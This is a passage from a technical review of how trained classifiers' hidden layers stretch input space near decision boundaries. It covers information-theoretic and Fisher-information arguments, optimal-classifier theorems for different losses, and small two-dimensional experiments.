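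$$\underbrace{H(Y|S)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{I(Y;S) - I(Y;R)}_{\text{coding}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y|r)\,\|\,g(Y|r)\big)}_{\text{decoding}}.$$

The ambiguity $H(Y|S)$ is the uncertainty about the class that remains after the input is known, and no network can reduce it. The mutual information $I(Y;S)$ is how much knowing the input reduces the uncertainty about the class, and $I(Y;R)$ is how much knowing the activity reduces it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the output probabilities are from the correct probabilities given $r$.

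At a given $r$, the average cross-entropy is $-\sum_y P(y|r) \ln g_y(r)$, which equals the entropy of $P(Y|r)$ plus the divergence. Averaging over $r$ gives $H(Y|R)$ plus the decoding term. $H(Y|R)$ exceeds $H(Y|S)$ by $I(Y;S) - I(Y;R)$.

Suppose there are two classes and the input fully determines the class, but noise in the hidden layer means the likelier class has a probability of only 0.9 given the layer's response. The coding term is then 0.325. If the output stage overconfidently assigns that class a probability of 0.99, the decoding term adds 0.144, for a total of 0.47. A better output stage could remove the decoding term, but reducing the coding term would require a better hidden representation.

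Processing cannot add information about the class, so $I(Y;R)$ is at most $I(Y;S)$ and the coding term is never negative. Minimising it means maximising the information the activity carries about the class. This holds for any class shape and noise strength, but it does not by itself imply stretching, because reversibly distorting a noiseless representation leaves the information unchanged. Stretching matters when there is noise, because the same amount of noise blurs a compressed region more than a stretched one.

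### From information to sensitivity

To describe this effect, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal assume that the layer's activity reflects a small number of features of the input. In the simplest case there is a single feature, $x = X(s)$. The categorical Fisher information measures how fast the class probabilities change with the feature:

$$F_{\mathrm{cat}}(x) = \sum_y \frac{P'(y|x)^2}{P(y|x)}.$$

This is the formula for the Fisher information of a classifier's output, but with the true class probabilities in place of the network's. It therefore describes the data. The neural Fisher information describes the layer, and measures how reliably the noisy activity reveals a small change in the feature:

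$$F_{\mathrm{code}}(x) = \int \left( \frac{\partial \ln P(r|x)}{\partial x} \right)^2 P(r|x)\, dr.$$

If the activity is a smooth function of $x$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every unit, $F_{\mathrm{code}}$ is the squared stretching divided by $\sigma^2$. With several features, it is the pullback metric divided by $\sigma^2$, or $J^\top J/\sigma^2$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the activity with respect to the features. If the noise is correlated between units, with correlation matrix $C$, the formula becomes $J^\top C^{-1} J / \sigma^2$. A layer can then become more sensitive in some places without stretching more, if its activity changes along less noisy directions there. Psychologists measure the same quantity from behavior, using the fact that an ideal observer's ability to discriminate two stimuli a distance $\delta x$ apart is $d' = |\delta x| \sqrt{F_{\mathrm{code}}(x)}$.

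For a wide layer with little noise, the information about the class is approximately

$$I(Y;R) \approx I(Y;X) - \frac{1}{2} \int \frac{F_{\mathrm{cat}}(x)}{F_{\mathrm{code}}(x)}\, P(x)\, dx.$$

The first term depends on which feature the network extracts, and the integral is the loss due to noise. By the Cramér–Rao bound, any unbiased estimate of $x$ from the activity $r$ has a variance of at least $1/F_{\mathrm{code}}(x)$. An error $e$ in $x$ changes each class probability by about $P'(y|x)\,e$. The divergence between the correct and the shifted probabilities is about $\tfrac{1}{2} F_{\mathrm{cat}}(x)\, e^2$. Replacing $e^2$ with the minimum variance $1/F_{\mathrm{code}}(x)$ gives the expression in the integral.

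An error in $x$ therefore changes the class probabilities a lot where $F_{\mathrm{cat}}$ is large, which is usually near a class boundary. Well inside a class, the same error hardly changes them.

### The price of sensitivity

If sensitivity cost nothing, the best layer would have as much as possible everywhere, and there would be no peak. The prediction depends on some limit to the total. If the limit is on the average of $F_{\mathrm{code}}^{\alpha}$, for a positive $\alpha$, the best solution is

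$$F_{\mathrm{code}}(x) \propto F_{\mathrm{cat}}(x)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

If the limit is on the total information that the activity carries about $x$, the neural and categorical Fisher informations are proportional. In both cases the neural Fisher information rises with the categorical one, but the height of its peak depends on the limit, which Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal do not derive from the weights of an actual network.

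Take two classes, + and −, with $P(+|x) = 1/(1 + e^{-4x})$. The log odds of the classes are then $L(x) = 4x$, and the boundary is at $x = 0$. For two classes, the categorical Fisher information simplifies to

$$F_{\mathrm{cat}}(x) = P(+|x)\, P(-|x)\, L'(x)^2.$$

On the boundary this is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 16 = 4$. One unit away, it is $0.982 \cdot 0.018 \cdot 16$, or about 0.28. The last two columns of the table give the best stretching, relative to its value on the boundary, under two limits for noise of constant strength.

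| $x$ | $P(+\mid x)$ | $F_{\mathrm{cat}}$ | Stretching, limit on information about $x$ | Stretching, limit on average $F_{\mathrm{code}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.68 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The benefit also depends on where the inputs lie. If they are spread evenly between −2 and 2 and the average of $F_{\mathrm{code}}$ is fixed, the best allocation of sensitivity loses 41 per cent less information about the class than uniform sensitivity does. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the reduction is only 12 per cent, because most of them are already near the boundary.

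### Directions and coordinates

With several features, the categorical Fisher information is a matrix. For two classes it equals $P(+|x)\,P(-|x)\,\nabla L\, \nabla L^\top$, which has a single non-zero eigenvalue. Its eigenvector points along $\nabla L$, which crosses the boundary at a right angle. With $M$ classes, the matrix has at most $M - 1$ non-zero eigenvalues.

The theory thus supports stretching across the boundary but gives no reason for sensitivity along it. In a feature space with more than $M-1$ dimensions, a layer that matched the categorical Fisher information perfectly would have a volume element of zero everywhere, although the approximation fails in that extreme case because it requires the inverse of $F_{\mathrm{code}}$. The theory is therefore an argument for a ridge of maximal stretching, and it does not establish the claim of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues about volumes.

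The peak also depends on the coordinates. If we replace the feature $x$ in the example with $z = 2 \arctan(\tanh x)$, the categorical Fisher information equals 1 at every value of $z$ and the peak disappears. The neural Fisher information changes by the same factor, so the ratio of the two and the information about the class stay the same. A claim about input space requires pixel coordinates, where both quantities are multiplied by $\lVert \nabla_s X(s) \rVert^2$, the squared rate at which the feature changes with the pixels. A peak at the boundary in $x$ becomes a peak at the boundary in input space only if this rate does not vary too much across inputs.

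### When the peak misses the boundary

Even in the feature space, the maximum need not lie exactly on the boundary. For two classes, the non-zero eigenvalue is

$$f_{\mathrm{cat}}(x) = P(+|x)\, P(-|x)\, \lVert \nabla L(x) \rVert^2.$$

The product of the two class probabilities is always largest on the boundary, where it equals ¼. The other factor in the sensitivity is the squared steepness of the log odds $L$. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, $L$ is linear, so its steepness is constant and the sensitivity is greatest on the boundary.

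With unequal covariances, the log odds $L$ are quadratic, so their steepness varies. The product of the probabilities is flat at its top, so even a mild change in steepness moves the maximum sensitivity off the boundary. If one class has more spread than the other in every direction, the maximum moves into the broader class, because the log density of the narrow class falls increasingly fast on that side and the log odds keep getting steeper.

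Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal illustrate this with one-dimensional classes centred at −1 and 1. Their formulas give the following values for the two cases they plot:

| Standard deviations | Boundary | Maximum of $f_{\mathrm{cat}}$ | Probability of the broader class at the maximum | Excess over the boundary value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 4% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 37% |

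They describe the displacement as typically small, and for similar covariances they approximate it as

$$\frac{4\, v^\top H v}{\lVert \nabla L \rVert^3},$$

where $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. The cube in the denominator makes the displacement tiny when the classes are well separated. In the second row of the table, however, the maximum is closer to the centre of the broader class than to the boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal acknowledge that it can be far away when one class has a much larger variance than the other. A measured peak slightly off the boundary is therefore compatible with the theory, but this also makes the theory harder to refute when nobody knows the true class distributions.

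### Testing the assumptions

The argument assumes that the classes overlap, so that some inputs are ambiguous, but few photographs could equally well show a cat or a truck. For two Gaussian classes centred at −1 and 1, a shared variance of 0.5 gives the slope of 4 used above. Reducing the variance to 0.05 reduces the overlap and raises the slope to 40. $F_{\mathrm{cat}}$ on the boundary then rises from 4 to 400, but inputs there become so rare that $F_{\mathrm{cat}}$ times their density falls from 0.83 to 0.03. The sensitive band also becomes a tenth as wide. As the overlap shrinks, the ideal ridge therefore becomes taller and narrower, and learning this ridge lowers the average loss by less.

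The argument depends just as much on internal noise. Most trained classifiers compute the same activity every time they process the same input, and for them the coding term is the same for every reversible map, however it stretches the space. But many networks have noise during training because engineers often use dropout, which switches off units at random or multiplies their activities by random factors. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal regard dropout as a counterpart of the noise in their model.

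The noise must also be weak enough for the activity to determine the feature to within a narrow range. This condition fails inside a class that the layer strongly compresses. The approximation is most accurate for very wide layers, but $F_{\mathrm{code}}$ usually grows in proportion to the number of units, so the loss due to noise shrinks as the layer gets wider. Stretching therefore has little benefit in a very wide network. *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2023) lists strong noise and noise correlated between units among its open problems.

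The theory describes the best representation for the full data distribution, but a real network learns from a finite sample. A large network can fit its training labels by assigning near certainty to ambiguous inputs, and its output probabilities then change more sharply than the true ones. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal observed that neural Fisher information rises between classes in networks trained on finite samples, including digit images. But they list estimating $F_{\mathrm{cat}}$ from data as an open problem, so on real images we can check whether sensitivity rises near the boundary, though not whether it follows the predicted curve.

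Even when a best representation exists, gradient descent may not find it. In the lazy regime, training reduces the decoding term but barely changes the hidden representation or the coding term.

### Internal noise and adversarial perturbations

In this theory, stretching near the boundary protects against random internal noise where it would do the most harm. Suppose that a layer stretches the feature by a factor of 1 and that its noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. A readout of the feature lands on the wrong side 37 per cent of the time for an input 0.1 from the boundary, but only 0.04 per cent of the time for an input one unit away. Tripling the stretching near the boundary reduces the first error rate from 37 to 16 per cent, while tripling it one unit away would make almost no difference.

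Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal apply the same reasoning to dropout. The activity of a network with dropout often resembles the activity that a slightly different input would produce without noise, so training with dropout is similar to training on additional, virtual inputs. Near a boundary, a virtual input can easily fall on the wrong side while keeping the original input's label. Stretching the space there keeps virtual inputs closer to the original, so fewer of them are mislabeled.

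Stretching makes internal noise smaller relative to the differences between inputs, because the noise is added after the feature map. An adversary instead changes the input before the map, so the layer stretches the adversarial change by the same factor as any genuine difference in that direction. If a layer triples its stretching and the output stage adjusts to it, the decision boundary stays in the same place in input space, and the smallest change that reaches it stays the same size. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect stretching to protect against adversarial examples. It does not imply that stretching causes them either, because an ideal classifier's output depends on the class probabilities at the perturbed input, however much the hidden layer stretches the space around it.

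## Theory: when stretching peaks on the boundary and when it does not

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal worked out the best hidden representation for a noisy network. Panahi and colleagues studied a noiseless classifier that has reached the lowest possible loss, and calculated its maximal stretching at the output probabilities, the logits and the last hidden layer. They found a ridge on the decision boundary in some cases, constant stretching in others, and a local minimum in one.

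### Two classes at the probability output

Suppose that two classes are equally common and that their inputs scatter around the centres $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The best decision boundary is then the flat surface halfway between the centres. Let $r(x)$ be the distance of an input from this surface, with a positive sign on the side of class 1. Comparing the two Gaussian densities gives the log odds

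$$\ln \frac{P(1|x)}{P(0|x)} = \frac{\lVert x - \mu_0 \rVert^2 - \lVert x - \mu_1 \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} = \alpha\, r(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}{\sigma^2}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is large when the classes overlap little. A classifier that minimises the average cross-entropy outputs the true probability of class 1, which is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\alpha r})$. Minimising the average squared error between the output and a label of 0 or 1 gives the same result, because if the true probability is $\eta$, the expected squared error is $\eta(1-\eta) + (p - \eta)^2$, which is smallest at $p = \eta$.

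The stretching is the slope of this function:

$$\lVert \nabla p \rVert = \alpha\, p\,(1-p) = \frac{\alpha}{4}\, \mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\alpha r}{2}\right).$$

The stretching equals $\alpha/4$ on the boundary, falls to half of that at a distance of $1.76/\alpha$, and is always perpendicular to the boundary. With $\alpha = 4$, as in the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, it falls from 1 on the boundary to 0.42 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.07 at a distance of 1. The same profile holds near a curved boundary wherever the log odds are proportional to the distance from it.

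Panahi and colleagues compared the formula with a trained network of four tanh units. After training with cross-entropy on 20,000 examples, the network classified 83.67 per cent of new inputs correctly, against 83.69 per cent for the best possible classifier. Its stretching, averaged along the boundary, correlated at 0.998 with the predicted profile and peaked at 0.507 instead of 0.5. The test was favourable, because the data came from the theorem's two Gaussians and the network had only 17 parameters to fit to 20,000 examples. It shows that ordinary training can get very close to the ideal solution when the theorem's assumptions hold.

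### Why this ridge is nearly built in

A ridge at the probability output requires very little of the network. For any two-class network with logit $z$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla p = p\,(1-p)\, \nabla z.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 on the boundary, where $p = 0.5$, and 0.0099 where the network is 99 per cent confident. For stretching to be as large at that confident input as on the boundary, the logit would have to be about 25 times as steep there. In logistic regression, which has no hidden layer, the logit is a linear score and is equally steep everywhere, so stretching forms a perfect ridge along the boundary. A lazily trained network, whose hidden layer has barely changed, can also have a perfect ridge. A network that has learned the wrong boundary tends to have a ridge along that boundary.

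Stretching does not have to peak on the boundary. A network could let the probability creep from 0.45 to 0.55 around the boundary and then jump to 0.99 further inside the class, in which case the stretching would peak at the jump. Even in a less contrived network, the peak lies exactly on the boundary only if the steepness of the logit is neither rising nor falling there. But the probability must rise by 0.98 between an input where it is 0.01 and one where it is 0.99, and past either input it can move at most 0.01 further in the same direction. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues make a similar point about the Fisher information at a classifier's outputs, writing that magnification near the boundary is "in some sense necessarily true" if the network is to classify points correctly. A ridge of stretching in the output probabilities is therefore weak evidence that training has reshaped the hidden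 representation.

### Three classes and the switch at 0.379

With three classes, even the probability output can lack a ridge. Panahi and colleagues place the class centres at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length $d$. Three boundaries meet in the middle of the triangle, and each runs outwards between two classes. On the boundary between classes 1 and 2, the three class probabilities are $a$, $a$ and $1 - 2a$. The shared probability $a$ is ⅓ at the meeting point and approaches ½ far out, where the probability of class 3 approaches zero.

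The stretching is now $d/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma^2)$ times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top$, where $p$ is the vector of the three probabilities. On the boundary this eigenvalue is $a$, and the most sensitive input direction points straight across. To find out whether the boundary is also a peak, Panahi and colleagues take a short step of length $s$ across it and expand the eigenvalue:

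$$a + \frac{a}{2}\, \psi\, t^2 + \dots, \qquad \psi = \frac{2 - 3a - 6a^2}{3a - 1}, \qquad t = \frac{d\,s}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The denominator of $\psi$ is positive along the whole boundary, so $\psi$ changes sign where its numerator does, at $a = (\sqrt{57} - 3)/12$, or about 0.379. If $a$ is smaller than this, the stretching rises on both sides and the boundary is a local minimum. If $a$ is larger, the boundary is a local maximum.

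This happens because the probabilities change fastest when one class's probability is close to ½. Near the meeting point, class 1 has a probability of only about ⅓ on the boundary, and a step into its region brings that probability closer to ½. Further out, class 1 already has a probability of almost ½ on the boundary, so any step moves it further from ½. The following values are for centres 2 apart and a variance of 0.5.

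| Distance from the boundary | Stretching, $a = 0.35$ | Stretching, $a = 0.40$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The exception covers a small part of the boundary. In this example, $a$ passes 0.379 at a distance of 0.13 from the meeting point, while the midpoint between two class centres is 0.58 from that point. The dip is also shallow, at 9 per cent below the neighbouring values for $a = 0.35$. If the classes overlap less, the affected part of the boundary is even smaller. With more classes, the switch depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. For ten equally spaced classes, if two tie at the top and the other eight are equally likely, the switch is at $a = 0.30$ by the formula of Panahi and colleagues, so the boundary is a local minimum only where the other eight classes together hold more than 40 per cent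 of the probability.

The choice between volume and maximal stretching matters here too. With two input dimensions, the volume element at the probability output is proportional to the product of the three class probabilities. This product has a local maximum on the boundary for every value of $a$, and it is highest where all three classes meet, which is where the FTLE dips along each boundary.

Panahi and colleagues trained a network with four tanh units and three outputs on 21,000 examples, and it reproduced the switch. Across the boundary, the FTLE had a local minimum at $a = 0.35$ and a local maximum at $a = 0.40$. On a grid of 321 by 321 inputs, the correlation between the network and the theory was 0.988 for the maximal stretching and 0.995 for the FTLE.

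### The loss function decides at the logits

The logit comes just before the conversion into probabilities, and there the result depends on the training loss. Suppose the two-class network trains its logit directly on the targets −1 and 1 with squared error. The best logit at each input is the average target there, which is $2\eta - 1$:

$$z(x) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha r}{2}\right), \qquad \lVert \nabla z \rVert = \frac{\alpha}{2}\, \mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\alpha r}{2}\right).$$

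This is the probability profile multiplied by two, with its peak on the boundary. Under cross-entropy, the best logit is the log odds:

$$z(x) = \alpha r, \qquad \lVert \nabla z \rVert = \alpha.$$

The stretching is now the same at every input. Both logits are zero at $r = 0$, so the two networks have the same boundary and make the same predictions.

| Measured quantity, $\alpha = 4$ | On the boundary | 0.5 away | 1 away |
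|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the probability (cross-entropy) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Slope of the logit (squared error) | 2 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Slope of the logit (cross-entropy) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The cross-entropy logit has no ridge because the softmax squashes the logit afterwards. A network trained with squared error has to do this squashing itself, since its logit must settle near −1 or 1 inside the classes. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists the best outputs for these two losses and for the hinge loss used in support vector machines. The best output for the hinge loss jumps from −1 to 1 at the boundary, which amounts to an infinitely narrow ridge.

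The constant stretching under cross-entropy depends on the classes being Gaussian with equal covariances. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the slope of the log odds is 1.43 on the boundary between the centres and 2.18 one unit further into the broader class, so the best cross-entropy logit stretches the interior of that class more than the boundary. The theorem shows that a correct boundary doesn't guarantee a peak in logit stretching, but other class shapes could still produce a ridge at the logit under cross-entropy. Panahi and colleagues report no test of the logit results on trained networks.

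### Stretching that the readout uses and stretching that it ignores

The last hidden layer adds another complication, because the output may depend on only part of what changes there. For two classes, the logit is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, $z = v \cdot \Phi(x) + b$. (With two output units, $v$ is the difference between their weight vectors.) Let $\hat v$ be the readout direction, which is $v$ scaled to length one. The movement $Ju$ that a small input step $u$ causes has one part along $\hat v$ and one part perpendicular to it:

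$$\lVert J u \rVert^2 = (\hat v \cdot J u)^2 + \lVert (J u)_\perp \rVert^2.$$

Only the part along $\hat v$ changes the logit. The stretching that the readout uses is therefore

$$\lVert \hat v^\top J \rVert = \frac{\lVert \nabla z \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

and it can never exceed the maximal stretching of the whole hidden layer. The used part has the same spatial pattern as the logit stretching, so a ridge in one is a ridge in the other. Maximal stretching and the FTLE at the hidden layer include the perpendicular part as well.

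Panahi and colleagues show with an example that the perpendicular part can move the peak off the boundary. The hidden layer has two units, and the readout ignores the second:

$$\Phi(x_1, x_2) = \big(\tanh(x_1),\ \tanh(2(x_1 - 1))\big), \qquad z = \tanh(x_1).$$

The boundary is at $x_1 = 0$, where the first unit is steepest. The second unit is steepest at $x_1 = 1$.

| | On the boundary ($x_1 = 0$) | Inside a class ($x_1 = 1$) |
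|---|---|---|
| Slope of the unit that the readout uses | 1 | 0.42 |
| Slope of the unit that it ignores | 0.14 | 2 |
| Maximal stretching of the hidden layer | 1.01 | 2.04 |

The maximal stretching is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. It is twice as large one unit inside the class as on the boundary, although the classifier's boundary is correct and its logit has a ridge there. The direction of maximal stretching doesn't reveal the problem either, because it points across the boundary at every input.

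Such a unit could persist through training. The gradient for a hidden unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, so if those are zero, the loss does not change the incoming weights. Unless weight decay shrinks them, the unit keeps the steep region it had at random initialization. In a wide network, many units with small outgoing weights could add this kind of stretching.

The same split may explain a small mismatch in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, where a ridge follows the decision boundary but does not quite coincide with it. Kuehn and Wöhrer attribute the gap to the final linear layer, which contributes to the prediction but not to their exponents.

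### When the hidden layer must have a ridge

Panahi and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a ridge at the hidden layer. For every input off the boundary, the total stretching at that input must be smaller than the used part of the stretching at the nearest boundary point. Since the used part is at most the total, the total stretching is then also smaller at the input than at that boundary point. The counterexample violates the condition because the total at $x_1 = 1$ is 2.04 and the used part on the boundary is 1.

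They also prove that a ridge must exist along a smooth piece of the boundary if the used stretching falls off fast enough with distance from it, and if the ignored stretching is zero on the boundary and grows slowly enough beside it. The zero requirement is strict because any small input step at the boundary would have to move the representation exactly along the readout direction or not at all. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails them may still have a ridge.

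In an actual network, the pattern held only loosely. Panahi and colleagues trained a small network with cross-entropy to separate two interleaved crescents of points, as a baseline for a fine-tuning method. It classified 97 per cent of the test points correctly. At 924 of 4,813 test points (19 per cent), the hidden layer stretched the input space more than it did at the nearest boundary point. Among points sampled along lines perpendicular to the boundary, the share was 44 per cent. If stretching were unrelated to the boundary, the share would be about half, so there was little sign of a consistent ridge in the boundary's immediate surroundings.

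The logit result makes it harder to explain a hidden ridge under cross-entropy. If the logit is linear, the stretching that the readout uses is the same everywhere, and the sufficient condition can't hold. Any variation in the hidden layer's maximal stretching must then involve stretching that the readout ignores. An ideal cross-entropy classifier for two Gaussian classes could still have a hidden ridge on the boundary, but its logit would be no more sensitive there than elsewhere.

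### What cross-entropy predicts for real networks

The linear logit is optimal for overlapping classes and unlimited data. If a network can classify every example in a finite training set correctly, cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights, because scaling up all the logits of a network that does so always reduces the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that, for a linear classifier in this situation, the length of the weight vector grows with the logarithm of the training time, while its direction approaches that of the separator with the widest margin. The logit stretching of a linear classifier is the length of its weight vector, so it grows without limit but is the same at every input.

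This can happen even if the classes overlap. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study noisy labels in a setting with at least as many dimensions as training examples, where a linear classifier can fit every label. They prove that endless training makes the expected loss on new data infinite and leaves the predicted probabilities wrong by a fixed amount. With a well-chosen stopping time, the probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. Gradient descent can therefore approach the ideal logit $\alpha r$ at an intermediate time and then overshoot it. (Their stopping rule uses the true parameters, so it is a guarantee about what is possible, not a practical recipe.)

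A deep network's logit can be steeper in some places than in others, and training on separable data encourages it to be steep near the boundary. Suppose that two training examples from opposite classes are 0.5 apart and that the network is 99.9 per cent confident about each. Their logits are then 6.9 and −6.9, so the logit must have a slope of at least 27.6 somewhere on the line between them. No such minimum applies between two neighbouring examples of the same class. Storm and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their ridges stop growing once a network has enough layers. They argue that the network's output needs to change by about one unit over the typical distance between neighbouring examples on opposite sides of the boundary.

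This argument gives a minimum slope between the classes but no maximum inside them. Squared error loosely limits the slope inside a class, because the logit has to stay near its target. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logit rises inside a class, though the decrease soon becomes tiny. If there is an empty gap between the classes, neither loss specifies the logit in that gap, where the boundary lies. The shape of the ridge there depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the course of training.

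The activation function also matters, because a logit computed from finitely many tanh units is bounded. Hu and colleagues point out that a logit that never exceeds $C$ can't represent a probability above $e^C/(1 + e^C)$, which is 0.993 for $C = 5$. A bounded logit must eventually flatten out, even under cross-entropy, but it may do so far from the boundary. For example, the logit $10 \tanh(0.4r)$ has a slope of 4 on the boundary, 3.42 one unit away and 0.28 five units away. If most inputs lie within one unit of the boundary, the stretching would look almost constant over the data, and a broad ridge might appear only on a map that extends well beyond the data.

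*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) explains that ReLU networks need not flatten out, because some of their linear regions extend to infinity. According to *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), almost every direction contains inputs far from the training data for which such a network is arbitrarily confident. The probability output is nearly flat at these inputs, while the logits keep changing at a steady rate.

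These differences affect what we can conclude from the published ridges. In their two-dimensional experiments, both Storm and colleagues and Kuehn and Wöhrer used tanh units and squared error, and both choices favour a ridge. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used cross-entropy and still found that the volume element at the hidden layer peaked near decision boundaries. This doesn't contradict the linear-logit theorem, which concerns a different place in the network and a different measure. But the volume element includes both stretching that the readout uses and stretching that it ignores. Measuring the slope of the logit at the same inputs would show whether the classifier's score is also more sensitive near the boundaries.

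## Experiments on small problems where the whole input space is visible

If a network has only two inputs, researchers can compute the stretching on a fine grid and draw it as a map, with the decision boundary on top. These maps show directly whether trained hidden layers form the ridges that the theory allows but doesn't guarantee. In two of these experiments, one with a wavy boundary and one with a circular boundary, narrow networks stretch the input space near the boundary, but the results for wide networks conflict.

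### A wavy boundary

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained networks with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, to tell whether a point lies above or below the curve $y = \tfrac{3}{5}\sin(7x - 1)$, which makes a little over two full waves across the square from −1 to 1. The training set had 400 random points from this square. The networks had one hidden layer of 5, 20 or 250 sigmoid units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and trained with cross-entropy for 10,000 passes through the data. (The appendix gives these settings for a version with two hidden layers of eight units.) The maps show the volume element at 1,600 grid points on a square that extends somewhat beyond the training data.

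Before training, the peaks of the volume element had no clear relation to the wave. In the widest network, the pattern was roughly the same in every direction from the origin, as the infinite-width theory predicts. During training, the network's decision boundary gradually bent into the shape of the wave, and peaks in the volume element formed near it. After training, the volume element was largest near the wave's crests and troughs at all three widths. The 5-unit network resolved the wave's shape poorly, while the 250-unit network had a clear peak close to the boundary.

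A formula from the same paper suggests why the crests and troughs stand out. For two inputs and $n$ hidden units, the squared volume element is a sum over pairs of units:

$$\det g = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{j<k} \left( \lVert w_j \rVert\, \lVert w_k \rVert \sin \angle_{jk} \right)^2 \phi'(z_j)^2\, \phi'(z_k)^2.$$

Here $\angle_{jk}$ is the angle between the weight vectors of units $j$ and $k$, and $\phi'(z_j)$ is the slope of unit $j$ at the input. A pair contributes only where both units are steep and their weight vectors point in different directions. Along a straight piece of boundary, the units that respond to it can all have nearly parallel weight vectors, so they stretch the space in one direction without enlarging areas much. At a crest, units that follow the rising side of the wave are steep in the same place as units that follow the falling side, so the area grows. If this explanation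 is right, maximal stretching in the same networks would form a more even ridge along the whole curve.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also trained a network with three hidden layers of eight units each on the same task. At all three layers, the volume element was higher near the boundary than in the rest of the square, and this contrast grew from each layer to the next. Most of the learning took place in the first layer, and the later layers mainly sharpened the contrast.

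### A circular boundary

Storm and colleagues trained networks of tanh units to tell points inside a circle from points outside it, with targets of 1 and −1. They minimised the squared error on 90 per cent of their 40,000 points, and varied the number of hidden layers and the number of units in each. They mapped the logarithm of the maximal stretching at the last hidden layer of these networks, which reached at least 98 per cent accuracy.

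In narrow, deep networks, a ridge of high stretching ran along the circle, similar to those in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*. In the deep networks, the direction of maximal stretching pointed straight across the ridge, so the networks were most sensitive to steps in the input that change the class.

The contrast increased with depth, but the maximal stretching on the ridge levelled off, at a higher value when the training points were more densely packed. The smaller of the two singular values kept falling exponentially with depth. The volume element is the product of the two, so on these ridges it must eventually shrink with depth. For example, if the larger value stayed at 10 and the smaller one started at 1 and was multiplied by 0.8 at each layer, the volume element on the ridge would be 6.4 after two layers and 0.28 after 16. The volume element could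 still peak on the ridge only if it shrank even more inside the classes.

Storm and colleagues also tried three initial weight variances in a network with eight hidden layers of 50 units. Before training, most FTLEs were negative with the smallest variance and positive with the largest. Training moved all three distributions towards a centre near zero. Storm and colleagues attribute this to the ridges, because a network that stretches space at the boundary and compresses it elsewhere has both positive and negative FTLEs.

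As the layers got wider, the ridges disappeared, although the networks still classified the points accurately. Storm and colleagues suggest that a wide network doesn't need ridges because its many hidden units map the inputs into a high-dimensional space, where a flat surface can separate the classes even if the hidden weights are random. To test this, they took networks with two hidden layers, left the hidden weights at their random starting values and trained only the output weights. The classification error fell as the number of hidden units increased.

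The test shows that a wide network can solve this task without changing its hidden layers, but it doesn't show that fully trained wide networks solve it that way. Full training still produced a lower error than keeping the hidden weights random, so changing the hidden layers helped somewhat.

### Rules about two angles

In both of these experiments, the network had to learn a single boundary. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) instead used tasks with intermediate steps. The network receives two angles, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, each as a point on a circle, so its four inputs are $\cos\theta_1$, $\sin\theta_1$, $\cos\theta_2$ and $\sin\theta_2$. All pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Each angle counts as "on" in one half of its circle and "off" in the other. The correct answer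 is 1 if exactly one angle is on in the XOR task, if both are on in the AND task, and if at least one is on in the OR task.

Brandon and colleagues measured stretching per unit of angle, and this choice of coordinates is enough to produce a ridge at the borders. A deep linear network has the same Jacobian at every point of its four-dimensional input space, but when they calculated its metric on the torus for the AND task, the stretching was not uniform. The network had learned to use the two sines and ignore the cosines. A sine changes fastest at angles 0 and $\pi$, where its circle switches between on and off, and is momentarily constant halfway between them.

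Nonlinear units make this peak much narrower. A unit with output $\tanh(3\sin\theta)$ has a slope of 3 at the border and 0.47 at 30 degrees away, where the slope would be 2.60 without the tanh. Brandon and colleagues also ran the AND and OR tasks with inputs from an ordinary plane, where the coordinates cannot create a ridge, and found the same overall pattern.

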